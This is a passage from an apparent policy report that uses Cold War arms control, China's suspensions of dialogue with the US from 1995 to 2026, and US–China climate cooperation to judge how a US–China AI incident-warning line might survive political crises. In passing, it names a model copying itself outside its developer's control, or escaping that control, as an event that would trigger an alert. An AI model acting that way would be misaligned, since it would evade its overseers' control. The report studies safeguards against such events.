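Work on detecting nuclear tests had more effect on policy. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near Soviet and American nuclear test sites. By July American scientists were taking measurements in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the main Soviet site. They measured how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which was needed to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from abroad. The project also showed that the Soviet government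 would let foreigners with monitoring equipment into an area it had kept closed for decades.

Evangelista credits such scientists with helping to persuade Gorbachev to accept inspection. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who arranged the project on the Soviet side, was one of Gorbachev's advisers. But Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, well before the Americans arrived, and when he resumed them in February 1987 the visitors had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The project depended on his policy and helped to shape it. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they ratified the 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The scientists' contribution was more specific than general goodwill, because they had shown officials that a form of monitoring was workable.

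The United States also helped the Soviet Union with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. It wanted Soviet weapons to be safe from accidents and rogue officers, since an unauthorised launch could have hit American cities. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that earlier contact between specialists was important to this cooperation, and that a lack of it impeded similar efforts with China and Pakistan.

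The comparison is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of contact. American officials also refused Pakistan because they feared that better locks would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND sees a similar risk with AI, because a model that is easier to control is also easier to use in a weapon. Some safety techniques improve capability more directly. For instance, training a model on human ratings can make it follow whichever values its developer prefers.

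### The INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and let each country station inspectors in the other. Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify". *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) argues that the proverb separates trust from verification when each depended on the other. Inspection exposes a government to spying and its leader to criticism at home, so in the paper's view Gorbachev accepted it only because he had come to trust Reagan.

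Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. In 1986 Gorbachev allowed on-site inspections under a new agreement on military activities in Europe. His generals resisted, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, accused the Soviet negotiator of "state treason". That October, in Reykjavik, the two leaders came close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Reagan would not restrict his missile defence programme. Dobrynin recalled that Gorbachev nevertheless came back saying he could work with Reagan.

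Gorbachev then made three large concessions in 1987. In February he dropped the main linkage in the talks, the demand that a deal on medium-range missiles wait for limits on missile defence. In June he accepted inspections of the places where the two countries made and stored the missiles. In July he offered to give up the Soviet missiles in Asia as well as those in Europe.

Washington did not make equivalent concessions, but it avoided exploiting his. Abraham Sofaer, then the State Department's legal adviser, later recalled three rules: the administration would not try to overthrow the Soviet system, would not gloat over Soviet concessions, and would keep negotiating on arms despite disputes over human rights and spying. Sofaer thought the third rule, compartmentalization, helped build Soviet trust.

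Wheeler and colleagues treat a willingness to accept vulnerability as the main sign of trust. This makes their argument partly circular, because they use Gorbachev's concessions as evidence of his trust and then use that trust to explain the concessions. They also have testimony from his aides, but most of it comes from later recollections, and the records from 1987 are less warm. Gorbachev remembered his April meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz as a milestone, but at the time he accused the American side of "very real extortion" and told colleagues that Shultz had brought nothing new.

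*Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg 1999) also describes the end of the Cold War as a story of developing trust. Even if that is right, most of the trust in the INF case came from summits between two leaders. The 1986 agreement on inspections in Europe is the closest thing to a small agreement that prepared the way for a larger one. It made inspection of nuclear sites easier to imagine, but Gorbachev had to overrule his own military to accept it.

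### Did the policy change first?

The record also fits a simpler explanation, in which Gorbachev decided that the rivalry was too dangerous and expensive and then looked for agreements. Some historians go further and say that the weak Soviet economy would have forced any leader to make concessions. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic weakness helped Gorbachev win support at home, but reply that Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, his closest competitors for the leadership in 1985, would probably have continued the confrontation.

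This is a reasonable answer to the economic argument, but it further weakens the theory of small steps. If the choice of leader made the difference, more than a decade of naval meetings, health projects and scientific exchanges under Brezhnev and his two successors had not been enough.

Some of the American trust in Gorbachev also came from what he did at home. In December 1986 he freed the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, and he was relaxing censorship well before the INF Treaty. Kydd's model helps explain why this was possible when trust was low. Gorbachev wanted these reforms for domestic reasons, so he would lose little if Washington failed to respond. A purely hostile government would also have found them hard to imitate, because they weakened the party's control.

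Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that scientific cooperation between the United States and China also began after a political opening, in the early 1970s, and soon extended to nuclear science, power and safety. Scientists on both sides were eager to work together, but they needed political leaders to let them.

### What outlasts a thaw

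Contacts and skills have outlasted good political relations. In 2016 the United States and China opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on the subject, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. But experts from the two countries still meet, and in July 2026 they met at the centre. A future government that wanted to resume official work would have experts who knew each other and a building designed for the purpose. Official work would still need a government decision, because the experts cannot share secrets or make commitments on their governments' behalf.

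For AI, this favours starting contacts early without expecting them to improve relations over Taiwan or trade. RAND suggests beginning with subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, which carry less danger of passing on advanced technology. American officials could learn from China's AI regulations, which already require some form of incident reporting. That knowledge would also help the staff of the incident channel, who will need to agree on what counts as a serious incident and what a warning should contain. They could settle much of that even if the two presidents stopped speaking, unless either government ordered them to stop too.

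## China's suspension of dialogues in crises with the United States, 1995–2026

Since 1995 China has broken off, cut back or refused official contact with the United States at least ten times. Seven of the ten breaks in the table below followed American dealings with Taiwan. The other three followed a bombing, a mid-air collision and the shooting down of a balloon. China has tended to cut military contacts first, including some meant to prevent accidents, whereas the Soviet Union kept its hotline and naval meetings with the United States going through the worst tensions of the 1980s.

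For the years up to 2010 the table follows the chronology that Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, compiled for the US Congress.

| Trigger | What China cut or refused | What continued | What restored contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1995: US visa for Taiwan's president | An air force commander's visit, cut short | Mapping, medical and air traffic work; some senior visits | Gradual recovery; Chinese defence minister in Washington after 19 months |
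| May 1999: NATO bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade | Military exchanges; US Navy visits to Hong Kong | Air traffic talks; a rescue exercise | US apology and compensation; defence talks after 8 months |
| April 2001: collision near Hainan | The US ambassador's calls, at first | Negotiations over the American crew | Crew's release after 11 days; Washington then limited contacts |
| October 2008: Taiwan arms sale | Some military exchanges | Anti-piracy work off Somalia | American requests; defence talks after nearly 5 months |
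| January 2010: Taiwan arms sale | Some military exchanges | Search for missing American servicemen | Approach of a Chinese state visit; senior defence talks after 10 months |
| August 2022: Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Eight kinds of contact | Embassies, trade | Presidents' meetings; climate talks after 3 months, military contacts after 15 |
| February 2023: US shoots down a Chinese balloon | The US defence secretary's call | Meetings between diplomats | Presidents' meeting after 9 months |
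| July 2024: Taiwan arms sales | Nuclear arms control talks | Other military contacts | No new round before the US administration changed in January 2025 |
| November 2024: Taiwan arms sales | A meeting of defence ministers | Maritime safety talks | Ministers' meeting after 11 months |
| December 2025: Taiwan arms sale | A visit by the Pentagon's policy chief | Maritime safety talks; summits | Unresolved in August 2026 |

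### Technical work and unanswered telephones

Some military contacts continued during crises. In March 1996, shortly before Taiwan's first democratic presidential election, China fired four missiles into the sea near two of the island's ports, and the United States sent two aircraft carriers. An American assistant defence secretary was in China at the time and signed an agreement on military medicine. In May 1999, two days after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a Chinese delegation that included military officers came to the United States to discuss air traffic control. The delegation toured an American air base while China was refusing other military exchanges.

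These projects gave China useful knowledge and attracted little attention, which probably protected them. But they could not help manage a crisis. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific during the missile crisis, told a Chinese naval officer in 1997 that he remembered wishing he had the officer's telephone number.

Prueher was ambassador in Beijing by April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. Immediately afterward, neither the foreign ministry nor the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would answer or return Prueher's calls. The direct line between the two presidents, in place since 1998, did not help either. Chinese officials may have been waiting for their leaders to decide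 what to say, in which case additional phone lines would not have helped.

Washington still wanted a telephone line between the two defence ministries. It formally proposed one in 2004, and the two sides signed an agreement in February 2008. An American admiral first used the line that May to discuss earthquake relief flights. But Defence Secretary Robert Gates did not use it when Chinese vessels harassed American surveillance ships in March 2009. The PLA did not promise to use it until 2011.

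### From arms sales to the eight measures

A 1979 law commits the United States to supplying Taiwan with arms for its defence, so Beijing regularly has arms sales to protest against. It does not always cut contacts in response. In April 2000 the head of the Chinese navy visited Washington while American and Taiwanese officials were holding their annual arms talks there. Bi Dianlong, a commentator on Taiwan, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that China had never cut off every level of contact over an arms sale (*中方警告“對台軍售就取消元首會晤”*, 2026).

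The broadest break came on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022) published the full list of eight measures. Beijing cancelled three kinds of military contact: talks between regional commanders, meetings on defence policy, and meetings on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. It also suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs, and climate change.

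None of the eight measures touched trade, where a break would have hurt China too. Washington, however, badly wanted Chinese help against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Beijing seems to have chosen subjects on which it thought Washington had more to lose.

Contact resumed from the top down. Climate talks restarted after Xi and President Joe Biden met in Bali in November 2022, and the two presidents agreed to restore military and anti-drug contacts a year later in California. Regional commanders did not speak until September 2024.

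Between those two summits, on 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was for weather research. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day. China's defence ministry refused, and later said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

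China next suspended nuclear arms control talks. On 17 July 2024, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China would "hold off" on a new round because of American arms sales to Taiwan (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). The previous round, in November 2023, had been the first formal one in almost five years (The Spokesman-Review, *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*).

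Taiwan may not have been the only reason. According to Wang (2024), in *Arms control consultations with US halted*, American officials had already told reporters that China had declined a follow-up meeting, so Lin was explaining an earlier refusal. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, argues that disappointing results in previous talks may have contributed. If so, counting suspensions by their triggers somewhat exaggerates Taiwan's importance, because an arms sale can also give Beijing a convenient reason to leave talks it finds unrewarding.

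Four months later China's defence minister declined to meet Austin, and Beijing again blamed arms sales. According to Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024), this was the first breakdown in the two militaries' talks in a year.

### Threats and restraint in 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan, the largest ever. Beijing responded more selectively than in 2022. In August 2026, Sing Tao Daily's *傳國防部次長訪華計劃受阻* (2026) reported that Chinese anger over the sale was holding up a visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief. But in May the two militaries had held maritime safety talks in Hawaii, and Xi had received Trump in Beijing.

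Beijing then threatened to cancel the September summit if the United States approved any new arms sale beforehand, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). Trump had said in May that such sales could be "a very good negotiating chip". When he received Xi at the White House on 24 September, a $14 billion sale was still on hold. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) quoted analysts who thought the delay might continue because the leaders were due to meet twice more that year.

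The threat may therefore have worked, although Wu (2026) reports in *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled* that Taiwan's defence minister said Washington had given no notice of a change in policy. Cancelling the summit would probably also have delayed the AI agreements that the two governments reached that month, even though arms for Taiwan have nothing to do with the safety of AI models.

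The two militaries kept meeting in November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes a meeting on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. China did not call off the Shanghai talks when the new American rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on their second day. None of the ten breaks in the table followed an export control. Beijing objects strongly to these controls, but it has usually answered economic measures with economic measures of its own. On this record, disputes over Taiwan are a greater danger to an AI warning line than chip controls are.

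### What a crisis line is for

American officials usually describe military channels as a safety measure. Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, said in 2011 that contacts should be reliable and continuous, and that neither side should use them as a reward or a punishment. On this view, a government that cuts a channel during a crisis gives up a safeguard when it most needs one.

Many Chinese officials have wanted agreement or trust to come before contact. Kan cites a 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, which found the American and Chinese approaches "diametrically opposed". The Americans wanted to begin with low-level contacts and build up to strategic agreement, whereas the Chinese wanted leaders to agree on strategy first and permit specific activities later. In 2011 Chen Zhou, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, said that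 Western militaries thought openness would produce trust, but the PLA thought trust had to come first. If contact depends on trust, it makes sense to suspend contact when the other side crosses a red line.

Beijing also disputes what causes the danger. American ships and aircraft gather intelligence close to China's coast, and at a maritime safety meeting in 2010 PLA officers said that no collision could be an accident and that American operations would be to blame for any that occurred. China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, said at a conference in Singapore in 2023 that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign forces to stay away. Some Chinese analysts add that reliable safeguards would make the Americans bolder. Kurt Campbell, a former American diplomat, thought Beijing also saw uncertainty as a deterrent, expecting the Americans to be more careful if they understood the PLA less.

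Bolder American patrols could cancel the benefit of a crisis line, but only if American behaviour changed a great deal. Suppose the two militaries have 100 close encounters a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of starting a crisis, for an average of one crisis a year. A line that halved the risk of each encounter would reduce this to one every two years, and the number of encounters would have to double to cancel the benefit. There is little evidence of such an effect. American surveillance ships were operating near China in March 2009, after months of reduced contact, and Washington responded to the harassment by sending a destroyer as an escort. The argument seems even weaker for AI, because a company is unlikely to test its models less carefully just because two governments can exchange warnings.

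Some Chinese officials have accepted that accidents happen. In 2010 Defence Minister Liang Guanglie compared the risk to a gun going off while someone cleans it. In November 2026 Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms to reduce misjudgements. The Chinese navy said the Shanghai talks were meant to implement the two presidents' agreement, which suggests that the order Chen described still holds, with officers allowed to meet once the leaders have agreed.

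Washington has not always followed its own principle, and it too has limited contact to show displeasure. It suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989 and did not resume them until 1993. After the 2001 collision, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restricted contacts and approved them case by case. Regular defence talks resumed in late 2002, but no US defence secretary visited China until 2005. In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on Li, then a general, over purchases of Russian weapons. It kept them in place when he became defence minister in 2023, and Beijing cited them when it refused a meeting with Austin. Secretary of State Antony Blinken also postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon. American officials can fairly reply that postponing a visit is different from refusing an emergency call.

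Some American arguments for talks would give Chinese officials good reason to suspect that dialogue is a favour to the United States. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that AI talks would give Washington "visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

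### How an AI warning line might survive

A written alert has an advantage over a telephone call because nobody has to agree to take it. The two governments could decide in advance which events require a message, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control. A duty officer in Washington would then send the alert regardless of the state of relations, and Beijing would receive it even if officials there had orders not to reply. Regular tests, like the hourly ones on the Cold War hotline, would reveal a broken connection before anyone needed it. But either government could still choose not to report its own accidents, and Beijing could receive American warnings while withholding Chinese ones.

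The evidence for relying on low-ranking technical staff is mixed. Medical and mapping specialists kept working in 1996, but China cancelled the maritime safety meetings in 2022. Junior staff are also the least able to speak without permission, which may have been the problem in 2001. They would need standing authority from their leaders to send and answer alerts. Since Beijing prefers agreements that start with top leaders, a presidential summit is a good time to ask for that authority.

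A third-party host could help by removing the need for a bilateral meeting that Beijing would otherwise cancel. In December 1999, before defence talks had resumed, American and Chinese forces took part in a rescue exercise run by Hong Kong's civil aviation department. Hong Kong is part of China and so was not a neutral host, but the exercise took place every year and did not depend on an invitation from either military. A neutral country or an international body could relay AI alerts in the same routine way. Relaying might delay the alerts, and neither government would want the host to learn about weaknesses in its networks. Encrypting the alerts would prevent that, since the host would know only that a message had passed through.

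The incident line also has to be useful to Beijing. China has been most willing to cut contacts that it thought Washington valued more, so American officials should avoid presenting the line as a way to learn about Chinese AI. Chinese officials would find it more attractive if they expected to receive warnings through it about American models attacking Chinese networks. The regular AI talks that will run alongside the line may also help, because Beijing could protest against an arms sale by cancelling a round of talks while keeping the line open, much as it delayed Colby's visit in 2026 while naval officers continued to meet.

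## US–China climate cooperation as a test, 2013–2025

Climate change is the closest precedent for AI cooperation between the United States and China, because for more than a decade the two governments tried to keep their work on a shared global danger separate from the rest of their rivalry. The best-known failure came in August 2022, when China suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but that suspension lasted only about three months. The much longer breaks, from 2017 to 2021 and again from January 2025, followed American elections. A détente might have prevented the 2022 suspension, but it would not have protected the talks from a change of president.

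### Refrigerants, targets and Paris

The cooperation began with a narrow subject, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are refrigerant gases that trap far more heat than the same amount of carbon dioxide. In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at Sunnylands, an estate in California, and agreed to work towards reducing them. A worldwide reduction could avoid the equivalent of 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, or about two years of global emissions, according to the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013). The two countries could work through an existing treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country had joined and which had already phased out several kinds of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. HFCs do not damage it, but many had replaced chemicals that did. In October 2016 the protocol's members adopted limits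 on HFCs in Kigali, Rwanda.

Obama and Xi announced national emissions targets in Beijing in November 2014. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States set a target of cutting its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China agreed for the first time to a peak in its carbon dioxide emissions, around 2030, and said that about 20 per cent of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. Its emissions could still rise for another 16 years, but according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* on the announcement, the energy target required 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new low-carbon generating capacity, more than the capacity of all China's coal plants at the time.

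These were matching commitments without inspection, the fourth of the five levels of cooperation. Each government chose its own target and said it "intends" to achieve it. The announcement also expanded joint research on cleaner vehicles, efficient buildings and carbon capture at coal plants.

On 3 September 2016 the United States and China joined the Paris Agreement together. The agreement, under which each country sets and reports its own climate targets, needed at least 55 members with 55 per cent of global emissions to take effect. After they joined, it had 26 members with 39 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General* (2016). The two countries accounted for nearly 38 of those percentage points. Enough other governments joined for the agreement to take effect two months later.

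Relations were not especially good in these years. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber security. In July 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and the United States supported the ruling. Climate work continued both times. But trade was growing and the presidents met regularly, so the agreements are only moderate evidence that climate cooperation can happen without détente.

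### Kerry's standalone issue and Wang's oasis

President Joe Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement on taking office in January 2021, when relations with China were much worse. A week later a reporter asked John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, how he would bring China to the table. Kerry called climate "a critical standalone issue" and said that the two countries had to "find a way to compartmentalize", according to the White House (2021) transcript. He also promised that Washington would never trade its complaints about intellectual property, market access or the South China Sea for progress on climate. He was partly addressing Americans who feared that he would make such a trade.

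Beijing rejected the idea the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said cooperation on particular subjects was "unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021*, 2021).

On 1 September 2021, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told US climate envoy John Kerry, who was in Tianjin for talks, by video link that the Americans wanted climate to be an "oasis", but an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021) records this remark and also that Wang wanted Washington, in return, to stop treating China as a threat and a rival and to act on two lists of complaints that Beijing had handed over in July. Kerry told reporters afterwards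 that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon", as quoted in *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*.

Wang's remark was partly a prediction and partly a threat, since Beijing would help decide whether climate cooperation survived. Kerry's offer had little appeal in Beijing because he was asking for help with one of Biden's priorities while ruling out any concession on China's. Some of the disputes that Beijing linked to climate, though not Taiwan, were related to emissions. In June 2021 the United States had blocked imports of solar materials from a company in Xinjiang over allegations of forced labour, and both countries needed cheap solar panels to reduce their emissions.

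Events at first went against the prediction. Ten weeks later, with none of Wang's main demands met, the two countries issued the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021) at a UN climate conference. China said it would write a national plan to control methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and reduce its use of coal between 2026 and 2030. The United States repeated its goal of carbon-free electricity by 2035. Both countries agreed to cooperate on measuring methane, to announce their 2035 climate targets in 2025 and to set up a working group that would meet regularly.

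The agreement was harder to carry out than to sign. Byford Tsang, an analyst at the think tank E3G, said the working group had produced no concrete results before China suspended the talks, according to Climate Home News' *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks*. CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* attributes the lack of progress to wider disputes between the two countries. Wang therefore seems to have been wrong about whether the two countries could reach an agreement while relations were bad, but closer to right about whether they could carry it out.

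### What the suspension stopped

The August 2022 suspension did less damage than Kerry suggested when he said it "doesn't punish the United States — it punishes the world", as reported by E&E News. On 10 August a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would keep its targets of peaking carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and reaching carbon neutrality before 2060, and would keep taking part in multilateral climate negotiations. Six days later Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. In September the Senate approved the Kigali limits on HFCs, with support from American companies that made the replacements.

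The envoys also kept talking. Kerry said that he and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, were in touch informally, without agendas, notes or decisions. *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak* (Bearak and Friedman, 2022) reported that they met at least three times in the opening days of the UN climate conference in Egypt that November. But Kerry said he needed a signal from the presidents to make the talks formal, and they gave it when they met in Bali.

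The United States and China continued to trade in clean technology and to argue over that trade. Both governments wanted the technology to spread, but each wanted its own companies to sell it. China complained in August that American sanctions on its solar companies were holding back its climate efforts. The Inflation Reduction Act added to the rivalry by favouring electric cars assembled in North America and, from 2024, denying its tax credit to cars with Chinese battery components. In May 2024 Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25 to 100 per cent.

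### The second Sunnylands agreement

Formal talks resumed, but reaching another agreement took a year. When Kerry visited Beijing in July 2023, Wang again told him that climate cooperation took place within the "overall climate" of the relationship, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Tackling climate crisis requires new definition of China-US cooperation* (2023). Bland's *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda* notes that Xi, speaking elsewhere during the visit, said China alone would decide the path and pace of its climate action.

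Kerry and Xie published the Sunnylands statement on 14 November 2023, the day before Biden met Xi in California. It started the working group that the two countries had agreed to in 2021. Each country would set a methane target for 2035 and advance at least five large carbon capture projects by 2030, according to S&P Global's *US, China to collaborate on large-scale CCUS projects* (2023). China had just published the methane plan it promised in Glasgow, about a year late.

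The statement's timing fits China's preference for leaders to agree before practical work begins. But it also followed two years of negotiation by Kerry and Xie, who knew each other well. The leaders' meeting probably provided a deadline and political cover more than ideas.

### Taiwan or elections?

On the day he returned to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement for the second time. The table compares the main breaks in cooperation by cause.

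| Break | Immediate cause | US–China relations | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Trump's first decision to leave the Paris Agreement | Fairly good; Trump had hosted Xi eight weeks earlier | About three and a half years |
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Bad | About three months |
| January 2025 | Trump's second decision to leave the Paris Agreement | Tense, then better after a trade truce in October | Continuing at the end of 2025 |

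Trump's first decision to leave the Paris Agreement came before his trade war with China, so bilateral tension cannot explain it. The trade truce of October 2025 did not revive climate cooperation, which shows that better relations are not enough if one government does not want to cooperate. According to a commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center, the first break came with Trump, but disputes over trade, human rights, Taiwan and other issues kept full cooperation from resuming under Biden. That seems fair, although the 2021 Glasgow climate summit was a partial exception.

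In 2021 a reporter asked John Kerry how other countries could trust American promises after the first withdrawal. He replied that investment and innovation would soon make the shift to clean energy impossible for any politician to reverse. According to the Asia Society, Beijing doubted that American climate commitments would last because Democrats and Republicans disagreed so widely. The doubt proved justified when the United States withdrew again. By November 2025 Kerry was complaining that the withdrawal had given China "newfound freedom from scrutiny", as quoted in Chatham House's *John Kerry says US under Trump becoming denier, delayer and divider* (2025). That September, China had still announced a target of cutting emissions 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. It was China's first target for an absolute cut, though many analysts thought it too low.

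Trump's order covered the Paris Agreement and other commitments under the UN climate convention. The Kigali limits on HFCs fared better because they belong to a separate treaty and had the Senate's approval. The AI agreements of September 2026 lack this protection. They depend on decisions by the two presidents, and a new American president could drop them without asking Congress.

### Why AI may be harder to separate

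AI changes faster than climate policy does. The HFC agreement took more than nine years to get from Sunnylands to American ratification. Nine years before the AI agreements of September 2026, researchers had only just published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Three months without climate talks made almost no difference to emissions, because targets run for decades and the policies behind them continued, but in that time an AI company can release a new model with abilities that negotiators did not consider in the last round of talks.

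AI also has much more military value than solar panels. The two governments worried about relative gains in solar, mostly in jobs and market share, but neither feared that better panels would give the other a military advantage. The chips that Washington most wants to keep from China are the ones Chinese companies need to train their best models, so Washington is restricting the same technology that the talks are about. American duties on solar panels caused a similar conflict, but Washington was not trying to stop China from making panels.

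Cheating on a climate agreement is easier to detect than cheating on an AI agreement, and failing to detect it is less dangerous. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, and satellites can detect large methane leaks. These methods are far from perfect. In 2015 China revised its coal consumption for some past years upward by as much as 17 per cent. But if China, which produces about 30 per cent of global emissions, hid a tenth of its emissions for a year, the world total would be wrong by about 3 per cent and the United States would be no less secure. A hidden AI training run could produce a model that gives its owner a real advantage, perhaps before anyone found out.

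Commercial incentives also differ between climate and AI. A Chinese company that sells more solar panels helps reduce emissions even if it wants to ruin its American competitors. AI companies also compete by selling more capable models, but higher sales do not make those models safer, and safety testing may even delay a sale.

### Why AI may be easier

Governments have more reason to act alone on AI safety than on climate. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each government is tempted to leave the work to others. A government that makes its own companies check whether a model might escape their control protects its own citizens first, so it has a reason to require the checks even if the other country does nothing, as long as they do not slow its companies much. This incentive favours cooperation on testing, but not an agreement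 to stop training more powerful models.

Frontier AI also involves few companies, whereas emissions come from countless power plants, factories, farms and cars. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay published at the University of California San Diego, counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier in both countries, compared with some 50,000 exporters affected by earlier trade controls. The essay also points out that American and Chinese AI developers have few subsidiaries in each other's markets, so fewer business interests could obstruct a common rule.

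The essay's claim that these companies are close to their governments is less convincing, because it also reports that the Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude models after the company insisted on conditions for their military use. The essay acknowledges that the spread of open models is shrinking the opportunity, since a rule for two dozen developers would not bind the people who download their models.

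Another student essay, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), argues that AI research contacts are more durable than climate cooperation because they never depended on presidents. Its main example is a dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began in 2019. Private foundations fund the dialogue, which has held twelve rounds and produced a joint glossary of AI terms.

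The essay compares unofficial AI contacts with official climate agreements, which somewhat understates climate cooperation, since Kerry and Xie also kept talking informally in 2022. It acknowledges that the AI research rarely reaches policymakers, and it anticipated that there might be no official framework for AI cooperation under Trump. One followed within months, even though Trump had twice withdrawn the United States from the Paris Agreement. He saw something to gain from AI talks with China but not from climate talks, and that difference mattered more than the general state of relations.

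## "Guardrails", "small yard, high fence" and the first AI talks, 2021–2024

Kerry's attempt to keep climate separate from the rivalry was part of a wider policy. President Biden and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, wanted to compete hard with China and deny it advanced chips, while working with it on dangers both countries faced. They summed up the policy in two slogans, "guardrails" and "small yard, high fence". They applied it to AI in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for a day to discuss the technology's risks. The two governments later agreed to a second round, but it never took place under Biden.

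### Competition with guardrails

In a video meeting with Xi in November 2021, Biden asked for "common-sense guardrails" to keep competition from becoming conflict. He meant open lines of communication between presidents, diplomats and military commanders, so that a misunderstanding or an accident would not start a war. The administration's October 2022 National Security Strategy had the same goal, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2022) noted.

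Sullivan explained the reasoning in two speeches. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), he said managing competition took "two willing parties", who had to keep talking "even as we take actions to compete". In January 2024, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, he described how this had worked over the previous year. High-level contact had stopped after the balloon incident in February 2023. From May, Sullivan met Wang Yi in Vienna and Malta, and three cabinet members and Kerry travelled to Beijing, before Biden and Xi met in California in November. The administration tightened its chip controls during the same period. Its officials used the meetings to explain the controls and did not offer to relax them.

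The Biden administration kept AI talks separate from other disputes on principle. Nixon had held back arms talks in the hope of Soviet help in Vietnam, but Biden's officials sought AI talks without first demanding better Chinese conduct over Taiwan or Ukraine, and they did not expect to make concessions on chips in return. They were not attempting a détente either. Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that competition was "a chronic condition" of the relationship, which no grand bargain could end.

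### Small yard, high fence

The second slogan, "small yard, high fence", meant that the United States would strictly limit exports of a few technologies with important military uses and let ordinary trade continue. In the 2023 speech, Sullivan said the restrictions covered "a narrow slice of technology" and rejected Beijing's description of them as a "technology blockade". As evidence, he cited record trade between the two countries the year before.

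In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (2024), he listed four questions that officials asked before imposing a control:

1. Is the technology fundamental to American security, or likely to become so?
2. Does the United States have a clear lead that rivals are trying hard to close, or is it behind and open to coercion?
3. Can rivals quickly find a substitute at home or in a third country?
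4. How many allies would join the control and stick to it?

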